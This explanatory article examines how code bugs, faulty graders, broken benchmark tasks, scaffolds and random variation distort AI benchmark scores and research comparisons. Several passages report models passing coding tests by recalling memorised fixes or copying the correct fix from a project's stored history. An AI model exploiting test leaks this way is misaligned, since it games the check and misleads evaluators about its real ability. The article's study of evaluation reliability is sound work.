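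EleutherAI's harness ranked Falcon-40B above both LLaMA models, while the other two programs ranked it below both. The harness also scored the weak GPT-NeoX-20B well above the 0.25 expected from guessing, so it narrowed the gap between strong and weak models from both ends. Hugging Face points out that if a team had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly, tested its copy with this harness and compared the result with Meta's paper, it would have concluded that its training had gone badly wrong.

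The difference in method may not explain the whole gap. Users in a Hugging Face forum thread also blamed a mistake in how the harness split text into tokens, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. They reported normal scores after two corrections to the code. EleutherAI then rewrote its MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face recalculated the leaderboard.

### Cutting off and misreading answers

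Later that year Hugging Face added DROP, which tests whether a model can find facts in a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate with them. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* reports that most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on all the other tests.

One mistake was that the harness ended each answer at the first full stop. This cut 12.25 to 12, so no model got a decimal answer right. The same rule let other answers run too long. Good models had learned from the examples in the prompt that another passage follows each answer, so after answering they began inventing the next passage, and everything up to the end of its first sentence was included in the answer.

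Another mistake was in the code that puts numbers into a standard form. The right answer to one question was 10. The model wrote 10, then started a new line and went on with a passage about a census. The code changed the reference answer to "10.0" but didn't change the model's "10", because a line break followed it instead of a space, so the grader found no match.

DROP uses the F1 score, which combines P, the share of the model's words that belong to the right answer, with R, the share of the right answer's words that the model gave:

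F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With no match, F1 is 0. If the number code had worked, one of the model's seven distinct words would have matched, giving a P of 1/7, an R of 1 and an F1 of 0.25. If a stopping rule had ended the answer at the line break, it would have left a bare "10", which even the faulty number code converts correctly, and the answer would have earned full marks. A programmer who fixed only the number code would have seen a modest improvement on answers like this one and might have stopped looking for other bugs.

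A user had already reported the overlong answers in Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), with an example from the model Mistral 7B. Hugging Face tried cutting the stored answers at the first line break and grading them again. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other tests, but regrading could not restore the missing decimals. Correcting the scores properly would have required running more than half of the examples again. The last full update had taken eight years of GPU time, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard instead.

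The leaderboard's mathematics test had a similar problem for longer. It contained 1,324 difficult problems, and a model had to end each solution with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The harness extracted the answer, converted it into a mathematical expression and compared it with the reference answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists mistakes at all three steps. The harness found no answer if a model put it in a box, as mathematicians often do. It couldn't read intervals, matrices or "100%", and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

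In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the grader, which took three lines of code, and regraded all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. On average a model gained credit for 61 more problems, or 4.66 points, but the gains varied widely. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because those models usually box their answers. A few models gained nearly 90 points in one branch of algebra. Some models rose 200 places or more in the leaderboard's overall ranking, although the top four kept their places.

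The old grader may have marked some wrong answers correct. It parsed the answer "2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0" as just 0. If it parsed the reference answer the same way, it would have accepted any equation ending in "= 0".

Whether a strict answer format is a mistake depends on what the test is for. Following instructions is a skill, and a program that uses a model's output may well need it in a fixed form. But a test of mathematics should not mostly measure that skill. Epoch AI reports that three older models scored 13 to 15 per cent on GPQA Diamond, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, because they did not format their answers as required. Those scores are almost no evidence of how much science the models knew.

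### Coding tests that reject working code

Programming tests avoid some of these problems because the harness runs the model's code instead of reading its answer. SWE-bench takes its tasks from bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The model receives a report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. The harness then runs tests that the model has not seen, and the fix has to pass all of them. Some come from the programmers who originally fixed the bug, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

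In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. The best score later rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks, or about 82, had serious faults.

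In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. One set of tests loads a function called get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests check for things that the task description leaves out. One description mentions only a missing solution to an equation, but the original programmers had fixed three problems, and the tests cover all three.

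OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4 per cent of the 500 would be faulty.

These faults can also raise a score. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a setting called edit_only, which the description does not ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a setting of that name. The project's code and release notes are public and were evidently in the model's training data. A faulty task of this kind favours a model that has memorised the original fix over one that solves the problem from the description.

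OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after another audit. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents ran the code and investigated the failures several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before looking at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent.

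The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The task description called for one space, but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

Much of the disagreement between the reviews concerned tests loose enough to let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. Without those tasks, the two estimates are close, at 24.7 and 23.3 per cent. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole benchmark, found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, which is roughly consistent with those estimates. Neither of OpenAI's reviews covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so they would have missed any fault the filter overlooked.

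Loose tests can overstate how well a model repairs security bugs. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* describes an experiment at Northwestern University with 112 real security bugs. Many benchmarks accept a repair if the input that used to crash the program no longer does. The newest of three Claude models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time by that standard, but about 61 per cent when the researchers ran the tests that the projects' maintainers had written for their own repairs. Some of the model's repairs had stopped the crash but left the flaw in place. The stricter tests were sometimes wrong too. For example, one correct repair failed because the agent had added its own test, which clashed with the maintainers' file.

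### Why broken tasks compress the top scores

Let a be the share of sound tasks that a model can solve, b the share of all tasks that nobody can pass, and c the share that everybody passes. Then

score = a(1 − b − c) + c

The highest possible score is 1 − b, and the gap between two models' scores is multiplied by 1 − b − c. If b is 25 per cent and c is 5 per cent, a model that solves 95 per cent of the sound tasks scores 71.5 and one that solves 85 per cent scores 64.5, so a gap of ten points becomes seven. The weaker model fails three times as many sound tasks as the stronger one, but its measured failure rate is only about a quarter higher. The score of 71.5 also understates how close the stronger model is to the maximum, because 25 of its 28.5 missing points are out of reach.

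The same arithmetic can make progress seem to stop. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the ceiling would be 83.6 per cent, and a model scoring 80.9 per cent would already be solving about 97 per cent of the sound tasks. But models do pass some faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 did, so the ceiling is not the same for every model. If no model could pass the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that reviewers considered too strict, too vague or misleading, the ceiling there would be about 75 to 77 per cent. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, so it must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing the project's conventions or remembering its code.

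The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 because models were copying the correct fix from the project's stored history. The replacement test changed the order at the top of the firm's index, where OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The Decoder also reports that a small coding model, IQuest-Coder, had earlier beaten much larger ones on SWE-bench in the same way, and that a developer found the project's future changes in its test environment. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch's version of the test deletes these future changes from the history and blocks internet access.

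Even a large number of errors in a test doesn't always change how it ranks models. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that specialists wrote and checked for Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, together 42 per cent of the original set. Scores rose, but the ranking stayed much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. When a reference answer is wrong, every model that can solve the problem loses the same mark, whereas DROP's stopping rule lowered some models' scores far more than others'. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that Stanford researchers screen for flawed questions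 statistically and have found some that both promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

### CORE-Bench, from 42 to 95 per cent

Before the FrontierMath corrections, the benchmark CORE-Bench had gone from less than half solved to almost completely solved within days, without a new model. CORE-Bench gives an AI agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper, and the agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. In November 2025, a group at Princeton tested Claude Opus 4.5 on it using CORE-Agent, the group's own scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs it step by step). The researcher Nicholas Carlini then tried the same model in Claude Code and looked into its remaining failures. Kapoor gives the score at each stage.

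| Scaffold | Grading | Opus 4.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Automatic | 42% |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand, with one impossible task removed | 95% |

Changing the scaffold accounts for 36 points and changing the grading for 17. Only the grading changes corrected mistakes in the test. CORE-Agent was working as intended, and some models did better with it than with Claude Code. Opus 4.1 scored 51 per cent with CORE-Agent and 42 with Claude Code. Kapoor does not know why Opus 4.5 was so different. He suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions hold back a stronger model.

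One grading mistake was statistical. Many scientific programs give slightly different results each time, so the test's creators had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95 per cent prediction interval. For three runs, the usual formula gives the average plus or minus about five standard deviations. If the runs produce 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the interval goes from about 0.77 to 0.87. But if a program produces exactly the same number every time, the standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width. The grader then rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the agent had chosen a reasonable reading that the creators had not thought of. These faults affected eight tasks. The task that the group removed relied on data from the paper that had disappeared from the internet.

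When the group built CORE-Bench, the best agent scored about 20 per cent, and such faults were hardly noticeable. A weak agent fails a task long before the grader's rounding rule could affect the result. As agents improve, they solve the sound tasks but still fail the faulty ones, so a growing share of the recorded failures is false. Kapoor concludes that automatic grading was good enough for the first 80 per cent of the benchmark, but people had to check the rest.

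Checking only one model's answers by hand also makes comparisons unfair. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a corrected score only for the top entry, at 95 per cent. The second entry, Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, has an automatically graded score of 62 per cent. The gap therefore reflects both a difference between the models and a difference in how carefully people read their answers.

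### Prompts, scaffolds and a wrong label

Scores also depend on choices that are not mistakes. Epoch AI compared how four software libraries run GPQA Diamond, which is just a list of four-option questions. Each library words its instructions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. That spread may be due to chance, because the test has only 198 questions and chance alone typically moves a score in this range by about three points. Repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

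Scaffolds have a larger influence. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. The programming interface used to reach a model can also affect its score, apart from any differences between providers. MiniMax, a Chinese company, reports a 23-point gap on TauBench between its own interface and the industry's standard one. In the Northwestern experiment, explaining to the agent how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ programs by 20 points.

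Choices about how to run a test can distort a chart of progress even if every score on it is correct. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. A line from an old model's score under the old set-up to a new model's score under the new one would combine gains from the model with gains from the set-up. Epoch AI gave the test a new version number, reran the most important models and left the old results out of its default chart.

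A wrong label is harder to notice, because nothing about the run looks unusual. Epoch AI discovered that its code had been running GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort when it was supposed to use high effort, according to Aigazine. Anyone who used those results to compare the two settings was comparing medium effort with itself. After the correction, high effort did slightly better on the tests, but both settings still had about 150 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the scale is fixed by giving GPT-5 (medium) 150 points, so the only new information was how little high effort gained. The mislabelled data had, by luck, suggested roughly the right conclusion, that the two settings perform about equally well.

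### False failures in tests of dangerous capabilities

A score that is too low is unfair to the model's developer in a product comparison, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it can also make a risky model look safe. Suppose a laboratory will add safeguards once a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that can do 60 per cent of the tasks that work is above that threshold. If bugs make 30 per cent of the set impossible, the model scores 42 per cent and the laboratory doesn't add the safeguards.

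Coding benchmarks have played a part in such decisions. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete programming tasks unaided as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. The original SWE-bench contained many tasks whose tests rejected correct solutions, so it could have led OpenAI to underestimate that risk. The later audits showed that SWE-bench Verified still had the same flaw.

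In its guidelines, METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposes dealing with this by dividing failures into three kinds. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a fix for it would work on almost any set of tasks. A real failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix might make the model do worse on other tasks. For example, an agent that runs out of time on a long task because it checks every step could check less, but it might then make more errors on a short task.

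METR always counts failures caused by bugs as spurious. Its examples of bugs include agent code that cuts off the task description, a grader that gives the wrong result, a missing file and a time limit that is too short. Some failures that don't involve bugs also count as spurious, such as a refusal on ethical grounds, because a person who stole the model could remove that habit with a little extra training. After a spurious failure, a tester can fix the problem and rerun the task, repair the damage and let the agent continue, or count the task as a success. Testers try to overcome real failures beforehand on a separate set of practice tasks, but any that appear in the final test still count as failures.

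Applying these rules requires reading the records of failed runs, because a score alone does not distinguish the kinds of failure. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* also advises laboratories to read these records. Even with the records, the cause can be hard to see. In the Northwestern experiment, a hidden background check in Claude Code made commands stall, which at first looked like a weakness of the model.

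Telling a bug from a tradeoff also requires judgement. If a browsing tool fails to display one web page that a task depends on, METR recommends treating the failure as a shortcoming of the agent, even though it looks like a bug. Special code for that page would fit the agent to the test without making it better at browsing. METR calls its guidelines informed guesses and had not run a full evaluation with them when it published them.

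The procedure can also overestimate a model, as METR acknowledges, if testers wrongly excuse a real failure as spurious. In a test of dangerous capabilities, overestimating is usually less harmful than underestimating, since it leads to a delay or an unnecessary safeguard. METR's rules reflect this preference. Testers may use their discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat, but not to lower the total score, and METR regards a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence that someone is gaming the test.

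## How can a bug make a new method look better than it is?

Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with a baseline, an existing method or model that shows what was possible before. The gain they report is the difference between two scores, and a bug can lower either one. Suppose that with correct code the new method would score N and the baseline B, and that bugs cost them n and b points. Then

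measured gain = (N − n) − (B − b) = (N − B) + (b − n)

The reported gain is the new method's real gain over the baseline plus any difference caused by bugs. If both methods would score 50 with correct code, and a bug lowers only the baseline's score by six points, the paper reports a gain of six points although the real gain is zero.

Even if bugs are equally common in the new method's code and the baseline's, researchers have less reason to look for them in the baseline. When a new method scores below the baseline, its inventors suspect a mistake and check their code, but a poor baseline score is the result they hoped for. Publication makes the imbalance worse. Suppose 100 teams each test a method that is no better than the baseline. Ten have a serious bug in the baseline's code, and ten have one in their own. The first ten see a large gain and publish, while most of the others give up.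 Baseline bugs then account for nearly all the published gains, though only a tenth of the teams had one.

Later papers can repeat the error. A team that trains the baseline with the same faulty library gets the same low score, which looks like confirmation. Another team may copy the score from an earlier paper to save computing time. Several papers can then report the same low score because of one bug.

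### Five methods with a common rival

This happened in research on teaching language models to solve mathematics problems. Standard training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict each next token in worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then learns from rewards for its own answers. Researchers call a model in this setting a policy, because it determines which token comes next. A mixed-policy method combines the two stages, so the model learns from its own answers and another model's solutions at the same time.

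There are many ways to combine supervised training with RL. LUFFY adds a stronger model's solutions to the model's own answers. ReLIFT collects problems that the model fails during RL and switches to supervised training on those. SRFT adds the supervised and RL losses and adjusts their weights during training. Prefix-RFT gives the model the start of an expert solution and lets it write the rest. HPT uses supervised training when all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, and RL otherwise.

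Papers on such methods reported better results than the two-stage recipe gave. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues showed that bugs in two libraries had weakened the supervised stage in several of these comparisons. When they corrected both bugs, the average score on mathematics tests rose from 48.3 to 54.0 for a supervised baseline using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights.

### The repair that lost most of the batch

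The more harmful bug was in offloading, a DeepSpeed feature that saves GPU memory. An optimizer such as Adam stores extra numbers for every weight, and these can take up more memory than the weights. DeepSpeed can keep these numbers in the computer's ordinary memory and use the main processor (CPU) to update the weights.

When offloading is combined with gradient accumulation, the code should copy the first mini-batch's gradients to the CPU and add those of every later one before it updates the weights. DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the developers' note on the repair, explains that the code copied only the first set and in effect dropped the rest. Limozin and colleagues describe the lost mini-batches as the intermediate ones, which would mean that the last one also counted. If a programmer split 64 texts into eight mini-batches, the model learned from only 8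 of the texts at each update by the first account, or 16 by the second.

No error message appeared, and training could continue because the remaining gradients still pointed in a useful direction. Adam's rescaling largely compensates for the total gradient being too small, but not for the missing texts. After the fix, the size of the gradients matched that of two reference runs, one using DeepSpeed without offloading and one using a different library.

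The bug came from an attempt to fix an earlier one. A previous version of DeepSpeed numbered the mini-batches 1, 2, 3, 4 in the first update and 0, 1, 2, 3 in every later one, and it copied gradients at the wrong moments. DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* made the numbering consistent and rewrote the condition for copying, but the new condition was also wrong. Someone pointed this out in a comment on the change, but the bug remained until Limozin submitted a correction. Another fix, *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, dealt with a related fault in the same code, which kept only the last set of gradients if a program computed them several times per update without using the library's own accumulation setting.

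Several popular training programs, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, rely on DeepSpeed, so they inherited the bug. OpenRLHF also averaged its mini-batch losses in the same faulty way Transformers had until October 2024. This made training less stable and lowered the score further, though by less than the optimizer bug did.

### How the corrected recipe compares

The five papers had weak supervised baselines for different reasons. The table also gives average scores on five mathematics tests for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta.

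| Method | Its supervised baseline | Score with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Trained with OpenRLHF, which had both bugs | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | Trained with Llama-Factory, which had the DeepSpeed bug | 15.6 |
| SRFT | Trained with a learning rate a tenth of that in the other papers | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | Copied from LUFFY | 17.0 |
| HPT | Not described in detail | 21.5 |
| Corrected SFT alone | | 33.9 |
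| Corrected SFT, then RL | | 43.7 |

On Llama, the corrected supervised stage alone beat every mixed-policy method by more than 12 points. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT come from their own papers, which used a different chat template. But LUFFY and ReLIFT, whose scores don't have this problem, did no better.

The gap was smaller on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been trained extensively in mathematics. The corrected two-stage recipe averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the mixed-policy methods. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT still scored higher, 62.5 to 59.9.

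To test whether the two-stage recipe won by using more computation, Limozin and colleagues cut its RL stage from 500 steps to 50 and raised the learning rate fivefold. The shortened version scored 55.6 on the mathematics tests and needed about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT.

The paper's explanation is that RL teaches little until a model can solve some of the problems. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of 50 and makes eight attempts at each problem, it will fail all eight about 85 per cent of the time, leaving the checker no correct answer to reward. Supervised training before RL gets the model past this point. On Llama, the RL stage of the corrected recipe began with about 60 per cent of the possible reward, while LUFFY and ReLIFT never passed 30 per cent in 500 steps.

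The evidence that the bugs lowered the baseline is strong, because the repaired code produced a better model and agreed with a separately written library, verl. The evidence against each of the five methods varies. ReLIFT's exact settings are unpublished, and HPT's developers say only that they "endeavored to follow previous works as closely as possible", so Limozin and colleagues had to assume that both baselines inherited the bugs. SRFT's learning rate was set too low, which repairing the libraries would not change. The bugs in supervised training also do not affect some claims, such as the 9.0 per cent advantage that *SRFT* reports over models trained with RL and no supervised stage. No one tested whether a mixed-policy stage would help a model that had already gone through correct supervised training.

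### Robots that were told the wrong task

A fault in a shared test can also favor one method over another. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. These models are slow, so researchers have found ways to skip or reuse parts of the calculation without retraining. These shortcuts only approximate the original model, yet some scored higher than the original in simulated tests.

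Chen and colleagues checked seven benchmarks and found 22 bugs. They then tested the model π0.5 and three accelerated versions of it, which ran 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast. The table shows success rates on two tasks before and after the repairs.

| Version | Spatial-Task, before | Spatial-Task, after | Place Shoe, before | Place Shoe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (baseline) | 0.4 | 53.2 | 65 | 74 |
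| DP-Cache-Fast | 0.4 | 52.8 | 68 | 69 |
| DP-Cache-Slow | 0.6 | 52.2 | 66 | 67 |
| ProbeFlow | 0.6 | 52.2 | 68 | 69 |

Spatial-Task is a group of tasks in LIBERO-PRO, which alters the tasks of an older benchmark. Its code took the robot's instructions from outdated file names instead of the new task definitions. In one case, the instruction was to turn on the stove, but the checker required it to be off. After the fix, the baseline's score rose from 0.4 to 53.2 per cent, which moved it from a tie for last place with DP-Cache-Fast to first place.

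This is the audit's most dramatic figure, but is weak evidence that the bug had favoured the accelerated versions. They improved almost as much as the baseline, so b and n nearly cancel in the formula above. The baseline was 0.2 points behind the leaders before the repair and 0.4 points ahead afterwards, which could easily be chance. The bug did hide that all four versions could do about half of the tasks.

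Place Shoe is a better example of a one-sided bug. The instruction was to put a shoe on a mat, but the checker also required the toe to point the way it did in the training demonstrations. The baseline sometimes put the shoe on the mat facing the other way, and the checker counted this as a failure. When Chen and colleagues removed the direction requirement, the baseline gained nine points and each accelerated version gained one.

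On another group of LIBERO-PRO tasks, the repairs raised the baseline from 8.6 to 20.0 per cent and DP-Cache-Fast from 9.0 to 22.2 per cent, so DP-Cache-Fast's lead grew from 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues treat unrealistic test designs separately from bugs. In one simulation, the robot had to move a fan that weighed 10 grams, so even a poor grip at the edge would hold it. DP-Cache-Fast succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts and the baseline in 40 per cent. With a realistic weight of 600 grams, DP-Cache-Fast succeeded in 33 per cent and the baseline in 38 per cent. The simulator had computed the fan's movement as its designers specified, so the original 21-point lead came from the unrealistic weight rather than a bug.

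### A component that was too good

In the cases so far, faults mostly lowered the baseline's score. A fault can also raise the new method's score, which makes n negative in the formula. An audit in chemistry found several examples.

Chemists can identify an unknown molecule by breaking it into fragments and measuring their masses, which gives a spectrum. MassSpecGym is a benchmark for programs that identify molecules from their spectra. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark and found problems in at least 18. Some were coding mistakes. In other cases, information about the test molecules had leaked into training, or a program could find the answer without using the spectrum.

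Many of the methods share a component called MIST, which converts a spectrum into a list of the molecule's likely structural features. A second network, the decoder, then turns the list into a molecule. When MIST processes several spectra together, the code pads the shorter ones with empty entries, which the network should ignore. Programmers usually ensure this by adding a very large negative number to the empty entries' scores, so that softmax gives them a weight of zero. MIST's code added 1 instead. Since e¹ is about 2.7, each empty entry got about 2.7 times the weight it would have had with no correction.

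With one widely reused set of MIST weights, the bug improved the results, although one would expect it to make them worse. A decoder called MolForge found exactly the right molecule in 31.75 per cent of cases when MIST processed spectra in batches of 24, but in only 10.73 per cent when MIST processed them one at a time, which requires no padding. With a newly trained version of MIST that had seen no test molecules, the figure was 3.29 per cent.

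The padding bug can't explain all of this. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the high scores by following the documented training procedure, and they consider the pattern consistent with leaked test data. Several teams built new decoders on these weights, and a reader would naturally have credited the decoders for the results. MolForge's lead over DiffMS, an older method that scored 2.30 per cent, shrank from 29 points to one, though MolForge still ranked higher. Liu and colleagues report that their corrections changed the overall ranking of such methods very little, so the errors affected the apparent amount of progress more than the order of the methods.

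Another fault favoured programs that read molecules as text. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a program picks the right molecule from a list of candidates. The right answers kept the spelling of the databases they came from, while the wrong ones had all been respelled in a uniform way by the same software. Liu and colleagues trained a program to recognise the odd spelling. Without using any spectra, it picked the right molecule 99.66 per cent of the time. When all the candidates were spelled uniformly, its accuracy was 8.20 per cent. A program that compares structural features instead of text could not have exploited the difference, so this bug could make a text-based method look like a breakthrough.

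Copied scores can mislead here too, because teams count correct answers differently. FRIGID, a recent method, scores 9.05 per cent if an answer only needs the right atoms with the right connections. The same predictions score 4.97 per cent if the answer must also match the molecule's arrangement in space. A team that used the first rule and copied a rival's score under the second could report a large gain without having a better method.

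FRIGID's developers have corrected their own result from 18.29 per cent to the 9.05 per cent given above. They reported the higher figure in an earlier version of their paper, when FRIGID's MIST component had been trained on artificial spectra of molecules chosen for their similarity to the test molecules. Five of FRIGID's seven authors also worked on the audit.

### Baselines that are weak without a bug

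A baseline can score too low even if its code works as intended, because it may not be the strongest alternative to the new method. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* examines an RL method for learning from textbook derivations and similar texts. Earlier evaluations had compared this method mainly with conventional fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on a better mixture of data was more efficient and more accurate than the RL method.

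In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised the baselines in seven widely shared papers on RL for language models. Some of these papers made surprising claims, such as that a model improves at mathematics after training on a single problem, or with random rewards. The three compared each paper's score for the model before RL with scores from the model's developers or from other standardised tests. They found that many of the papers' scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after RL than it had before RL when tested properly.

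They blame how the papers tested the untrained models: unsuitable prompts, code that failed to find the answer in the text, the wrong temperature or too low a limit on length. Some of these are evaluation bugs, such as a parser that misses correct answers. Others are poor choices, such as a plain prompt where a few worked examples would have helped. Both make the untrained model look less capable than it is. If RL then teaches the model to write its answers in a form the test accepts, the score rises even though the model's reasoning may be no better.

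*Spurious Rewards* shows how much a reported gain can depend on the baseline. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training with random rewards, and 28.8 points with correct ones. It put the untrained model's score at about 49 per cent, but a standardised test gave the same model 64.3 per cent. If the higher score is the right baseline, the gains shrink to about 6 and 13 points.

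But this subtraction combines scores from two different test set-ups. The better set-up might also have raised the trained model's score. If it had added 15 points to both, the gain would still be 21.4. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not retest the trained models, so their critique leaves the size of the gains uncertain but doesn't show that there were none. To measure the gains, someone would have to run both models through the same test, so they ask researchers to publish their trained weights and the models' individual answers.

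*Spurious Rewards* also makes a narrower claim than its critics might suggest. It says random rewards draw out reasoning in "certain models", and reports that they often fail with Llama 3 and OLMo 2. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later linked such contradictory results to how well a model's existing abilities fit the task.

### Separating format from reasoning

A grader that ignores formatting can show how much of a gain comes from formatting. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen model with a strict grader, which required the right answer inside a particular pair of tags, and a lenient one, which accepted it in any form. After a short period of RL, the share of answers with the tags rose from 9 to 53 per cent, and strict accuracy rose from 5 to 17.5 per cent. Lenient accuracy changed much less,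 so most of the apparent improvement was in formatting.

Training for a further 2,000 steps raised lenient accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent, a gain that the tags cannot explain. In another test, Du and colleagues took 29 school mathematics problems that a model had got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model without RL solved all 29 at least once. RL had made correct solutions more likely but had not made any of these problems solvable for the first time. This is a real improvement, because a model that is reliably right is more useful than one that is only occasionally right, but it is a narrower one than learning a new skill.

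### Luck on a test of 30 questions

Chance can produce a gain even when the code and settings are correct. The standardised score of 64.3 comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Prabhu, a co-author, also worked on the critique of the seven papers, so the two are not fully independent.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to pick tokens. Many papers rely on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. A model's scores on small tests like this typically varied by 5 to 15 points from run to run. Moving a model to a different computer cluster changed its average by up to 8 points, and switching to a different test library lowered one model's score from 22.2 to 17.7.

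Random variation can favour a new method if researchers choose which scores to report after seeing them. Suppose a team saves five equally good versions of a model during training and tests each one once. If a single run typically misses the true score by 4.8 points, the best of the five will on average score about 5.6 points too high. If the team tests an equally good baseline only once, it will on average report a gain of about that size. Unlike a bug's effect, this gain disappears when someone repeats the test.

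Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many published models under the same conditions, running each of the smaller tests ten times. Open-RS is a family of small models trained with RL, and its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent. In the retest, its three versions scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.7 for the model they started from. Most other models trained with RL from the same starting point also showed no significant gain.

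Some improvements held up. DeepScaleR, which also started from that model, scored 37.0 on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 30.3, compared with 22.3 for the starting model. RL also helped models that had not yet been trained to reason using a stronger model's solutions. With Oat-Zero, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from the higher baseline of 64.3 per cent to 79.4 per cent on MATH-500. Qwen's own fine-tuned version of the model scored 82.9, so an existing method had already achieved a larger gain.

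## How are silent bugs found?

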